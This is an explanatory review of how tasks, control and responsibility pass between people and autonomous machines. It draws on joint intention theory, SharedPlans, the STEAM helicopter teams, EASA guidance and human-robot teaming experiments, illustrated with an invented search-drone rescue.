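# Handing tasks over between people and autonomous machines without ambiguity

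## What is handed over, and how it becomes unclear

A transfer, or handover, passes a task, or control of a vehicle or robot, from one party to another. People often make transfers among themselves, as when one nurse relieves another at the end of a shift. If one party is a machine that can work alone for a while, a person can assign it a task. The machine can also start a task or take control without an instruction at that moment (self-initiation), and it can return a task or control to a person (hand-back). The holder of a task is the party that should now carry it out.

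Some machines raise the problem more than others. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on teams of people and machines, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation does a narrow, pre-programmed job under conditions that a designer or operator fixes in advance. An autonomous machine has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations its designers did not plan for. They acknowledge that the distinction depends on the observer, since both kinds of machine run on algorithms. Still, a pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as a passenger picks a floor in an elevator, and few people would treat a drone flying as their wingman that way. Software agents now raise the same questions. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for rules on when an agent should act, ask for information, seek authorization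 or return control.

In an invented example, a hiker has not returned from a day walk, and a rescue operator at the trailhead has a tablet and a search drone with a thermal camera. The operator outlines the eastern slope on the map, and the drone flies over it in parallel strips. The drone can leave its route to inspect a heat source off to one side. It can also hand the search back to the operator if the trees become too dense for the camera or the battery runs low.

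### Task, control, authority and responsibility

The search on that slope involves four things that everyday speech tends to confuse. The task is the piece of work, here searching the eastern slope. Control is steering the aircraft from moment to moment. Authority is the right to decide or act, for instance to leave the route. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome, for instance to explain why nobody searched a strip if the hiker was lying there.

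They often travel together, which is why people confuse them. They can also come apart, as a few moments from the search show.

| Moment | Task | Control | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator assigns the eastern slope | Passes to the drone | Passes to the drone | The drone may choose its path inside the area; the operator may override | Stays with the operator |
| The operator steers around a power line by hand, then lets go | Stays with the drone | Passes to the operator and back | Unchanged; the operator uses the override | Stays with the operator |
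| The drone leaves its route to inspect a heat source | The drone suspends one task and starts another | Stays with the drone | Depends on whether the operator granted the right to divert | Stays with the operator |
| A second operator relieves the first | Stays with the drone | Stays with the drone | The override passes to the second operator | Passes to the second operator from then on |
| The drone hands the search back | Passes to the operator | Passes to the operator | Returns to the operator | Stays with the operator |

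At the power line, only control is handed over, and this happens twice. By contrast, when one operator relieves another, the drone keeps flying exactly as before, but responsibility for it passes to a different person.

Responsibility does not pass to the drone in any row. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) holds that people and machines can both have ability and authority, but only people can bear responsibility. Regulators have so far reached much the same arrangement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) preparatory guidance on machine learning, *EASA Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), allows a partial release of authority to systems that act under a person's oversight, while the person using the system remains accountable for the operation.

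Even there, the wording is ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a pilot and an AI system descend an aircraft together, and the system "takes responsibility for the speed" while the pilot looks after attitude and trim. The system takes on a task and the control that goes with it, but the duty to answer for the descent is not transferred. It is unsettled who remains responsible under more advanced automation, where the person may have little or no part in the operation. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists this among the questions that regulators should put to applicants.

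Keeping responsibility with a person is easy to write into a procedure and harder to make fair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems, which amounts to an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and should answer only for what they had authority over. Suppose the drone's software alerts the operator two seconds before the drone hits a cliff. The operator has full authority to take over but no real ability to do so, which breaks the first rule. Making the operator answer for a search plan that the tablet lets them confirm but not change breaks the second rule. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calls this second failure a responsibility-authority double bind. It also separates role responsibility, meaning the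 duties for which a person is accountable to others, from causal responsibility, meaning how much the person actually contributed to the result. An operator who approves every result from a thermal detector that performs much better than they do may have full role responsibility but very little causal responsibility.

An operator who has given up control still has work to do. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) describes a common pattern in which a person does a task by hand and then lets a machine take over. Even when the machine is highly autonomous, the person gives some attention to monitoring it in case the task is handed back. The paper also places a separate handover phase between manual and autonomous work. A transfer therefore takes time, and during it the person and the machine may be working from different assumptions about how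 far it has got.

### Three questions a transfer must settle

A transfer is ambiguous when the parties can come away from it with different beliefs about who holds the task, what state it is in, or what its purpose is. This can happen without anyone being careless, because each party may be relying on good information that the other lacks.

Mistakes about who holds a task come in two forms. In one, both the person and the machine act. The operator sees the drone turn off its route, thinks this is a fault and steers it back, while the software keeps commanding a turn toward the heat source. The drone swings between the two commands and does not search the area. This mistake is easier to make with a second person on the team, because each may think the drone is theirs to direct. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) addresses this "unsafe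 ambiguity about whose input the robot should follow". It proposes a headset display that shows who is in charge of the robot, for how long and over what, along with any pending approvals and who may override.

In the other form, neither party acts. The drone reaches dense forest, posts a message on the tablet handing back the search, and hovers. The operator, who is on the radio to a ground team, glances up and assumes the drone is inspecting something closely. The software has marked the search as returned, but the operator thinks the drone is still searching, so nobody searches the slope. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe the same error on the road, where a driver assumes the car has control while the car's system treats the driver as having it. This is probably the worse error for a search party, because conflicting commands show immediately in how the drone flies, whereas a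 task that nobody holds can look just like one that is going well.

The parties can agree on who holds the task and still be mistaken about its state. Suppose the drone hands the slope back after 14 of 20 strips, and the map shades all 14 as covered, but the canopy blocked the thermal camera for the last three. The operator reasonably resumes at strip 15, while the hiker is in strip 12. A state mismatch is a difference between the condition the receiver assumes and the actual condition of the task or machine. This one does lasting damage because nobody goes back to ground that the map shows as covered.

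Purpose is the easiest of the three to leave out, because the sender knows it too well to mention it. The operator extends the search area to include a mountain hut, thinking the hiker may have sheltered there, but the drone receives only the instruction to photograph the hut. It returns with a sharp picture of the roof and none of the door or the windows, because it never flew round to them. The right party held the task and finished it, but the operator knows no more about where the hiker is.

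Published advice on handovers covers these questions unevenly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, wants a handover to convey:

- the current state and any hazard the machine has detected;
- the active task;
- the system's limitations;
- the actions still available, and the time left to respond.

The survey also calls for a record of who or what was in control, when authority changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took control. It warns that without this record, each party may expect the other to act. The list covers state well, and the record would settle most disputes about who held control. But the list includes a task's purpose only as far as the task's name implies it, and "photograph the hut" implies very little. EASA's guidance is better on this point because it includes the goal behind the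 machine's action or decision among the things an explanation to the user might contain.

### Cooperation and collaboration

How much the parties need to tell each other depends on when they decide who does what. EASA bases its middle level of AI, "human-AI teaming", on this difference.

In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's goal. It follows a predefined allocation of tasks and gives the user feedback on what it decides and does. The user and system don't need a "shared vision" or shared situation awareness (a common grasp of what is going on). In collaboration, they work jointly toward a shared goal, share their awareness of the situation, and readjust both strategy and task allocation in real time. EASA calls communication paramount for collaboration but not for cooperation. The agency's September paper keeps both terms. The successor draft, Proposed Issue 03, builds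 on them and adds systems whose user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) opened that draft to comment until August 12.

Cooperation and collaboration differ in their allocation pattern, which is the set of tasks the system holds at a given time. The pattern is predefined in cooperation but changes as the work goes on in collaboration. Both have a fixed allocation scheme, which is the whole set of tasks that the person or the system could ever hold. In either arrangement, EASA requires that a given task belong to the person or to the system, "but not both at the same time".

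The search drone can work under either arrangement. The arrangement is cooperation if the team agrees before take-off that the drone will fly all the strips and the operator will judge all the images until the drone returns at a set battery level. It remains cooperation even if the drone leaves its route to circle heat sources, provided the team agreed in the briefing when the drone would do so and who would be responsible for what in the meantime. An operator who wants to know where the search stands can then tell from the briefing who should be doing what.

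In collaboration, the drone might propose in mid-flight that the operator take the wooded part by hand while it flies the open scree, and the operator can agree, refuse or offer something else. After the first such exchange, the pre-flight briefing no longer shows who is covering the woods, so the two have to communicate to establish it. In EASA's cockpit examples, a pilot might tell the system to handle radio communication for the rest of the flight, or ask it to run a single check while the pilot is busy on the radio. EASA adds that each party needs to know how aware the other is of the situation, because if only one of them registers a change, they will have different ideas of who is doing what.

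EASA's approach is sound on who holds a task, but less so on what state the task is in. A briefing cannot establish in advance which strips the canopy will spoil, so even a cooperating drone has to report what it did and how well, and the feedback that EASA asks for in cooperation must include this. A fixed allocation also lasts only until somebody overrides it. EASA lets the user intervene at any time under both arrangements, and an operator who takes the controls has made an unplanned transfer.

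Collaboration therefore depends on a shared mission model, which is both parties' matching knowledge of the goal, the plan, the roles and the current state, and on an exchange of signals to keep it up to date. A handover signal is a word, display, sound or movement meant to offer, accept or confirm a transfer. An acknowledgement is a reply showing that a signal arrived and, if it repeats the content, how the receiver understood it. A mode is a setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input. For example, pushing the operator's stick might tilt the camera in one mode and the whole aircraft in another. A fallback is what the machine does if a transfer fails or nobody answers. The drone, for instance, might climb clear of the trees and fly back to the trailhead.

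## The shared mission model and the duty to inform

A shared mission model has six parts. For the operator and the drone searching for the hiker, they might be:

- the goal, which is to find the hiker and not just to fly 20 strips;
- the plan, which is to fly the strips in order and leave the route only for heat sources;
- the roles, with the drone flying and flagging images while the operator judges them and directs the ground team;
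- the current state, including which strips the trees spoiled;
- the conditions for stopping, such as finding the hiker, nightfall or a rescue helicopter entering the valley;
- what each party knows about the other, for instance that the camera cannot see through dense canopy, or that the operator has been on the radio for five minutes without looking at the tablet.

The two versions must agree on these points, but they need not be identical. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines a shared mental model as the overlapping knowledge of each other's role that people and software agents need to collaborate. Each partner can still have specialized abilities that the other does not understand. The operator can ignore how the drone plans its route, but must know that it counts a strip as flown even if trees hid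 the ground.

The tablet map is a shared display that can help maintain a mission model but cannot replace one, because the operator and the software may interpret the same shading differently. *Navigating Team Cognition*, a conference paper, proposes a richer display called Goal Terrain, which would chart goals, subgoals, progress and forecasts. Both people and software agents could query it. Goal Terrain would at least show the operator the goal, but the operator would still have to look at it and read it correctly.

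A shared plan covers the agreed steps and who does them, but it doesn't change when the canopy ruins three search strips. Shared situation awareness covers the present state, but the operator and the drone could have the same information about the battery level, the wind and the drone's position and still differ on whether the search stops at dusk.

The plan the parties agree on at the trailhead starts to go out of date when one of them detects the first heat source, so they need a rule for when to inform each other. Philosophers and computer scientists worked one out around 1990.

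### Joint intention

In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) asked what acting together involves beyond acting at the same time. Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate through signs and rules. The formal argument, in the companion paper *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), begins with a single agent. An agent committed to a goal believes that the goal is not yet achieved and wants it achieved. It keeps wanting this until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone.

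Suppose that A is leading B home by car. Each intends to do their part and knows that the other intends to as well. If A realizes that he does not know where B lives, he has to give up the goal of leading B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Likewise, B can pull over to enjoy the view once he recognizes his own neighbourhood. Even if neither happens, the convoy is fragile because each driver knows that either could. If A makes an odd turn, B might conclude that A is lost. A might drive on when B stops with engine trouble, thinking that B now knows the way. Levesque and colleagues conclude that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

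A shared commitment cannot be defined by treating the pair as one agent and replacing belief with mutual belief. (Two parties mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.) Under this definition, the pair would keep the goal until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. But if A privately discovers that the goal is impossible, he must drop it at once, even though the definition requires the pair to keep it until B knows too. These requirements contradict each other, so a pair whose members might make private discoveries could never have had such a commitment. Ending the commitment as soon as mutual belief lapses also fails, because any doubt about the other party would then end the agreement.

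The solution is a weaker kind of goal that survives a private discovery. A team member has a weak achievement goal if one of these is true:

- the member believes that the goal is not yet achieved, and wants it achieved;
- the member has privately discovered that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and is committed to making this mutually believed.

The computer scientist Milind Tambe restates the full definition in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). A team has a joint persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when three conditions hold:

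1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will hold p as a weak achievement goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant (because q is false).

A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action together, with the mutual belief throughout that they are doing it.

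The duty to inform follows from the third condition. When a member discovers that the goal has ended, that member stops pursuing it, and the joint persistent goal no longer exists. But the weak goal persists, and the member can satisfy it only by making the discovery mutually known. Levesque and colleagues prove this for goals that have been achieved or have become impossible. Their 1990 version treats irrelevance only as an escape clause, but Tambe's restatement extends the duty to cover it. The extension matters in rescue work, where a search can become irrelevant because the missing person turns up somewhere else.

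Because each member has a duty to inform the others, they can rely on one another without keeping watch. For example, B can follow A through an odd turn because A would have signalled if he were lost.

Suppose the drone finds the hiker in strip 12. Its software matches the thermal image to a person, marks the search as complete and moves to the next job in its queue, photographing a footbridge. The drone held the task, finished it and stopped on correct information. The operator sees only a drone leaving the slope with eight strips unflown. It might have a fault or a low battery, or it might have abandoned the search because of the trees. The operator sends walkers to search those eight strips while the hiker is still lying in strip 12.

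Under a joint commitment, the drone could stop searching but would still have to tell the operator that it had found the hiker. An entry in the flight log would not be enough. Levesque and colleagues compare the commitment to a contract, where a party must be prepared both to do the work and to show that it is done. The drone should therefore keep reporting the find until the operator acknowledges it. The operator has the same duty to the drone. If the hiker walks into a pub in the next valley, the operator should call off the drone rather than leave it flying until the battery runs down.

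None of this requires the drone to have a mind. A "belief" can be an entry in its memory, and a "commitment" can be a rule that keeps a job open until some condition is met. The theory does assume that the parties can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is hard to guarantee over a mountain radio link. It may also require more than teams need. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) give examples of joint behaviour without common belief in the standard sense. They argue that a variant, action-stamped common belief, is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. This variant concerns what each party believes at the time it acts, so an operator who reads the drone's report two minutes late can still act jointly with it.

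### Unfinished plans and eroding common ground

The duty to report an ended goal gives partners little guidance on how to divide the work before then. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with a theory called SharedPlans. In its main example, a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They both have to know how they will make the dessert. Neither needs the details of the other's dish, but they need to avoid conflicts, such as both wanting the same pan at the same time.

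For Grosz and Kraus, a group with a collaborative plan has:

- mutual belief in a way of doing the whole job, which may be incomplete;
- individual intentions that the job get done, and that partners succeed at their parts;
- an individual or a joint plan for each part.

Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She also intends *that* Dan manage to make the lasagna. This gives her a reason to leave him the pan, help if he gets stuck and tell him if the oven fails, but does not oblige her to cook the lasagna herself. A drone built on the same principle would have a reason to report the spoiled strips even after it had finished its own flying, because the ground team needs to know about them to do its part.

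SharedPlans also allows for plans with gaps. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe, and the group may not yet have decided who does a given part. A plan can also become less complete, as when someone turns out to be unable to do their share and the group has to revise its approach. Similarly, when the drone hands back the wooded strips, this leaves a gap in the search plan. A mission model that records the gap is much safer than one that deletes the task from the drone's list without adding it to anyone else's.

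*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004; published as a book chapter in 2005) starts from studies of conversation. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and that let them depend on each other. Klein and colleagues stress that it is a process of checking and repair, because it is always eroding as partners see different data and interpret it differently. Their list of what partners most need to know about each other includes roles, routines, skills, goals and "stance", which covers things like fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities that plans tend to leave out.

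"Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity" proposes that any joint activity rests on a Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to keep coordination going. Like joint intention theory, from which the paper borrows the example of a convoy, the compact requires anyone leaving the activity to tell the others. It also commits the partners to watch for losses of common ground and repair them, whether or not a goal has ended.

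One of their cases shows why the extra duty is needed. An airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas to Miami and arranged a reroute with the captain and air traffic control. He then turned to the 30 or so other aircraft he was responsible for. Later, the next control centre along the route rejected the change and put the flight back on its original path. The captain agreed, assuming that the controller knew about the storms, but the controller had incomplete information. The aircraft was trapped behind the weather, circled until fuel ran low, and flew through the storm front to land.

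A duty to report an abandoned plan would have sent the captain back to the dispatcher, who could have explained the reroute again, but it would not have made the captain mention the storms to the controller, because the captain thought the controller already knew. Klein and colleagues call this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party wrongly assumes that another knows something. The other does not ask about it because they do not know it matters, and the first takes their silence as confirmation.

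### STEAM and the helicopters that waited

Tambe had seen teams fail without a general rule of this kind. His group built software pilots for attack helicopters in a commercial simulator used for military training. A company of up to eight helicopters would fly to a holding point and wait while one or two scouts went ahead, then move up when the scouts reported. The programmers wrote the coordination by hand, for example by giving the scout a step that told the others when it had finished. This worked with two or three pilots, but as the teams and missions grew, they failed repeatedly in the demonstrations of 1995 and 1996. Each fix handled one special case and did not prevent the next failure.

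Tambe's replacement was STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules based on joint intentions, with some ideas from SharedPlans. Each pilot keeps a private record of its own situation and a separate "team state", its copy of what the team mutually believes. The team state is a shared mission model in software, and a pilot can change it only as part of a team task.

To begin a team task, the pilots go through these steps:

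1. The leader broadcasts a request and commits itself to the task. If the team has not formed a joint commitment within a time limit, the leader repeats the request.
2. The other pilots wait for the request, and then each in turn broadcasts its own commitment.
3. When every pilot has committed, the joint intention exists and work begins.

The duty to inform applies to each pilot from the moment it commits, so a leader that discovers the task is pointless while still collecting replies must report this. In the underlying theory, a member may refuse, and then no joint commitment forms. STEAM has no such negotiation, and subordinates go along with the leader.

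When a pilot's private record shows that a team task is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, but the team state does not yet show this, the pilot must broadcast it before the task can end. The broadcast also includes any information needed for the next task. For example, a pilot that spots a tank on the route home tells the others to stop following the route and gives the tank's position and direction so they can avoid it.

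The table sets some of the original failures beside the rules that deal with them.

| Failure in the simulator | What happens under STEAM |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off the fight and flew home alone, leaving the company behind | The commander must tell the team before ending a team task |
| One pilot processed its orders early and set off while the rest were still at base | No pilot starts until all have committed |
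| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour | The pilot reports that the detour has become irrelevant |
| The orders assigned no scout, and the company waited indefinitely | The pilots detect the empty role, and another group volunteers |
| The scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report | The pilots infer that the scout's role has failed, and fly home if nobody can replace it |

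The duty to inform does not help with the last of these failures, because a crashed scout cannot report anything. STEAM therefore needs a separate rule, in which the designer declares how a team task depends on its roles. For example, waiting for the scouts succeeds only if both the scouts and the others do their parts, so losing the scouts makes the task impossible. The team then looks for a substitute who can do the scouts' job and has no critical duty elsewhere.

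This works only if somebody notices the loss. The simulated pilots could infer it from the helicopter's destruction. An operator whose drone has gone behind a ridge has no such evidence, and a drone that has crashed there looks the same on the tablet as one that has nothing to report.

Tambe reports that STEAM addressed all nine of the failures he lists, although it handles a lost radio message only by resending it. STEAM teams took part in about ten military exercises, and expert human pilots assessed them favourably. All 283 rules carried over unchanged to a second kind of mission, with transport helicopters. This is good evidence that general rules work better than hand-written special cases. It is weaker evidence about people, because every member of these teams ran the same rules and could be relied on to do its duty.

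### The price of a message

A duty to inform can overload the team with messages. In Tambe's experiments, a "cautious" team that communicated every time it started or ended a team task sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as a selective team on the same mission. With more than six helicopters in the attack mission, the cautious team could no longer keep up with real time on the same computer.

His answer begins from the wording of the theory, which demands mutual belief and not messages. If everyone can see that the helicopters have reached a waypoint, nobody needs to announce it. STEAM therefore weighs each message. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending a task properly, C_c the cost of sending the message, τ the probability that the others do not already know, and C_mt the penalty if they act out of step as a result. The expected values are:

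- with a message: B − C_c
- without a message: B − τ × C_mt

So the pilot should send the message when τ × C_mt > C_c.

Some invented numbers illustrate this for the drone. Suppose a message takes one minute of the operator's attention, and there is a 90 percent chance (τ = 0.9) that the operator is not watching the video. If failing to learn that the drone has found the hiker would waste 60 minutes, the expected waste from not reporting it is 0.9 × 60 = 54 minutes, far more than the one minute the message takes. Failing to learn that the drone has finished strip 6 might waste half a minute, for an expected waste of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 minutes, so the drone should not report it. Reporting the hiker would be worthwhile even if the operator were almost certainly watching (τ = 0.05), since the expected waste would still be 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes. The overload objection is a good one against constant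 progress reports, but it has very little force against reporting that the goal has ended, which happens once and matters a great deal.

Often the machine is not sure. If δ is the probability that the event really does end the task, and C_n is the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes:

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

If a warm shape has a 20 percent chance of being the hiker, the left side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 60 = 10.8. If a false "found" would call off the ground team for 30 minutes, the right side is 1 + 0.8 × 30 = 25. The right side is larger, so the drone should not announce a find. STEAM has a milder message for such cases that warns of a possible change without ending the task. The drone could use it to report a possible sighting that it will check.

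In a test with four helicopters under six sets of conditions, the selective team completed its mission every time. It sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them rose and more when visibility was poor. A "reckless" team, which sent messages only when the stakes were high, got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions. The reckless approach succeeded in one transport mission with only one or two messages, but failed when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late.

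The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs. Designers had to supply the costs, for which STEAM used rough values of low, medium and high. STEAM estimated τ by assuming that whatever one pilot could see, its neighbours could see too. This is reasonable for identical helicopters flying together, but wrong for a team that pairs a thermal camera with a person holding a tablet.

*ConTaCT* (Unhelkar and Shah, 2016) uses a different method to estimate what teammates know. Each agent keeps an estimate of every teammate's map. When it discovers something new, such as a blocked passage, it can keep its old plan, change its plan without telling anyone, or change its plan and tell everyone. It picks the option with the highest expected reward for the team, counting both the penalty for sending a message and the risk of poor coordination.

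They tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on simulated rescues, in which every agent had to reach a known location before a deadline with a map that was about 30 percent wrong. The main comparison was with agents that never acted on news without sharing it. In 50 trials with five agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with a small charge for each message, the results were:

| Method | Successful rescues | Messages sent |
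|---|---|---|
| ConTaCT | 35 | 32 |
| Always share news before using it | 39 | 95 |
| Never communicate | 26 | 0 |

Across the experiments the method cut messages by about 60 percent or more. Unhelkar and Shah call the difference in success marginal, but four more failed rescues in 50 is a serious loss if lives are at stake and messages take few resources to send. The messages saved were also all about the route. The goal was fixed and known to everyone, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could safely withhold the news that a goal had ended.

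The agents also knew exactly how their teammates planned, which nobody can know about a person. Shah said in an article on I-Connect007, an electronics industry news site, that the group had not yet tried the method in teams of people and robots. She expected it to matter more there, because a stream of irrelevant updates would overwhelm a person. The group later tested a different method with 15 people, as described in Unhelkar, Li and Shah's *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020). The robot that planned its messages did better than one that followed hand-written rules, and spoke slightly more often, an average of 5.4 times per task against 4.4.

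## Shared models built into machines, and what trials found

A machine that decides when to inform its partner needs its own model of the mission, including an estimate of what the partner already knows. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divide such a model into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. Engineers have given machines both kinds of model, as written records, libraries of named manoeuvres or habits learned from the partner.

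### Records, plays and learned habits

A symbolic record is a list of statements that software can add, delete and compare. The search drone might keep one list of what it takes to be true and another of what it thinks the operator believes. After the trees spoil strip 12, the lists might change like this:

| Moment | Drone's record of strip 12 | Drone's estimate of the operator's belief |
|---|---|---|
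| The drone has flown the strip | Flown but not searched | Searched |
| The drone has sent a report | Flown but not searched | Unknown |
| The operator replies that walkers will cover strip 12 | Flown but not searched; the ground team holds it | Not searched |

At first the two lists disagree, which gives the drone a reason to speak. The operator's reply updates both lists because it reveals what the operator believes and names the new holder. Similarly, according to *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024), a person who suspects that a teammate misunderstands the situation will change their own plan or communicate.

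An engineer can read such a record afterwards and see why the drone did or did not report something. But the record can hold only the kinds of statement its designers provided. If they left out "flown but not searched", the drone cannot record or report that problem.

A library of plays defines more of the shared model before the mission. The term comes from team sports, where one call tells every player what to do. The US Air Force Research Laboratory used plays in IMPACT, a control station from which one operator could direct a dozen simulated air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. The operator calls a play, such as inspecting a point, and gives a location. The software then proposes a vehicle and a route, which the operator accepts or edits. The play gives the software the operator's aim, which it would otherwise have to infer from a string of waypoints, and saves the operator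 from specifying every turn.

A well-designed play would have prevented the mistake with the photograph of the mountain hut. Its designers would have worked out the purpose in advance, so a play called "check building for a person" could include the door and the windows. Plays are less useful for conveying the state of a task, since the name of a search play doesn't indicate which strips the canopy spoiled.

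Machines can also learn what a particular partner tends to do. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, published in 2013, Nikolaidis and Shah borrowed a method from human teams, whose members sometimes train by swapping jobs. A person placed screws and a robot drilled them. Some people want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, while others prefer to place them all first. The robot kept estimates of what the person would do next and of what the person wanted it to do. Training alternated between two phases:

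1. Each partner did its own job, and the robot updated its estimate of the person's next action.
2. They swapped jobs, and the robot learned what the person wanted from it by watching them do its work.

The experiment had 36 participants, who trained in a virtual environment before working with a real robot. A comparison group trained the robot by rating its actions. After cross-training, the person and the robot moved simultaneously for 71 percent more time than in the comparison group, and the person was idle for 41 percent less time. Both groups gave the robot information during training, so that alone cannot explain the gain. The person's model may have improved as much as the robot's, because swapping roles also gave people practice at the robot's job. The task could be done in only a few orders, whereas a search can be done in far more. A drone that had learned one operator's habits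 might also mispredict what the next operator would do after a change of shift.

### Robots that offered to start the repair

In 2020, Gervits and colleagues gave robots shared mental models, and teams with these robots did better than a baseline without the models. Edgar, McWilliams and Scheutz (2023) built on this result in *Improving Human-Robot Team Performance with Proactivity and Shared Mental Models* and tested what robots should do with such a model.

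They put 23 participants, one at a time, in a virtual spaceship with two robots. Tubes on the ship kept breaking, and the team had to repair them before they became unfixable. Each repair passed from the person to the robot and back: the person switched the tube off, the robot repaired it, and the person switched it on again. Meanwhile the participant had to log geological reports from a rover, which kept their attention elsewhere. All the robots had shared mental models, knew the overall goal and chose for themselves where to patrol. They differed only in how they communicated:

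- *reactive* robots patrolled silently and gave information only when prompted;
- *active* robots also volunteered news of breaking tubes;
- *proactive* robots also offered to start repairs, and reminded the person of steps they had committed to but not finished.

Every participant worked with all three kinds, in random order. In the results below, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the robots' behaviour had no effect.

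| Comparison | Share of tubes repaired | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Active against reactive | No clear difference (p = 0.73) | No clear difference (p = 0.65) |
| Proactive against active | No clear difference (p = 0.12) | Shorter (p = 0.04) |
| Proactive against reactive | Higher (p = 0.024) | Shorter (p = 0.0039) |

Edgar and colleagues conclude that volunteering information is not enough, and that robots need to take responsibility in shared tasks. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because a trial with 23 people can easily miss a modest benefit. The two measures also overlap. A tube that nobody repaired counted as 200 seconds, so extra repairs would tend to shorten the average time as well.

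Still, the pattern makes sense for a person who is busy with something else. If the robot only reports a broken tube, the person has to decide what to do about it, but if the robot offers to repair it, the person only has to agree. The reminders may have helped just as much. If the person forgets to switch the tube back on after a repair, the job stalls, and only the proactive robots gave reminders. The experiment introduced offers and reminders together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also does not test the shared model itself, because all the robots had it.

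### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

Lyons and colleagues report that human teams whose members offer information unasked generally perform better, and that high-performing teams get the information they need with fewer questions.

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers examined whether a software teammate could coordinate with human crewmates. Their three-member crews flew a simulated drone to photograph a series of targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled speed and altitude, and a photographer set the camera. Each needed information that the others held, and they shared it by text message. For example, the pilot had to learn the altitude limits at a target from the navigator, and the photographer had to tell the others when a picture was good enough for the crew to move on.

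The experiment compared 30 crews. The pilot was software in ten crews, another participant in ten, and an experienced member of the research staff in the other ten. Crews with the software pilot matched those with a participant pilot on overall mission score but processed individual targets less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot did best on most measures.

In a separate analysis of team communication, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that crews with the synthetic pilot volunteered and requested less information than all-human crews. Crews that volunteered more information tended to have better overall awareness of the situation. The software could therefore do the pilot's task well enough, but it was poor at anticipating what its crewmates would need and when. An overall mission score can hide this weakness, because people compensate for a quiet teammate by waiting or working around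 it.

The pilot's clumsiness in chat is out of date, because its command of language was very limited by current standards. But newer models may still fail to volunteer information, since a model can answer any question fluently without detecting that the photographer is about to need an altitude.

*Let's Think Together!* compared all-human teams with teams of three that included one or two AI members, using a simulated emergency-response centre. Communication helped both kinds of team develop a common understanding faster. Messages about actions and explicitly shared goals were particularly useful in the mixed teams. Even so, people trusted their AI teammates less and perceived less shared thinking in their teams, and the similarity of the members' mental models was inconsistent.

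### Advice, consent and veto

Machines that give people the same information can still leave them with different amounts of work. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested four such arrangements with simulated drones. Each participant supervised four drones that flew themselves along possible convoy routes and photographed soldiers. The team had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the participant then chose the route free of enemies. In every five-minute mission the drones missed two targets. They also mislabelled two, except in the manual arrangement, where they did no labelling. The analysis included 41 of the 49 people who completed the study.

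| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels a target | The person | The person, after seeing the drone's suggestion | The drone, but the person must confirm or change the label | The drone, and the person may change the label later |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
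| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto did significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and stress. The comparison between advice and consent is the most informative, because participants received the drone's classification in both conditions. Under advice, a message told them that a drone had classified the soldier as friendly, and they still had to select the label. Under consent, the drone had already selected it. Providing the drone's classification helped only when the drone also selected the label by default. Some participants said that under advice they still had to check every picture, so it felt like the manual condition.

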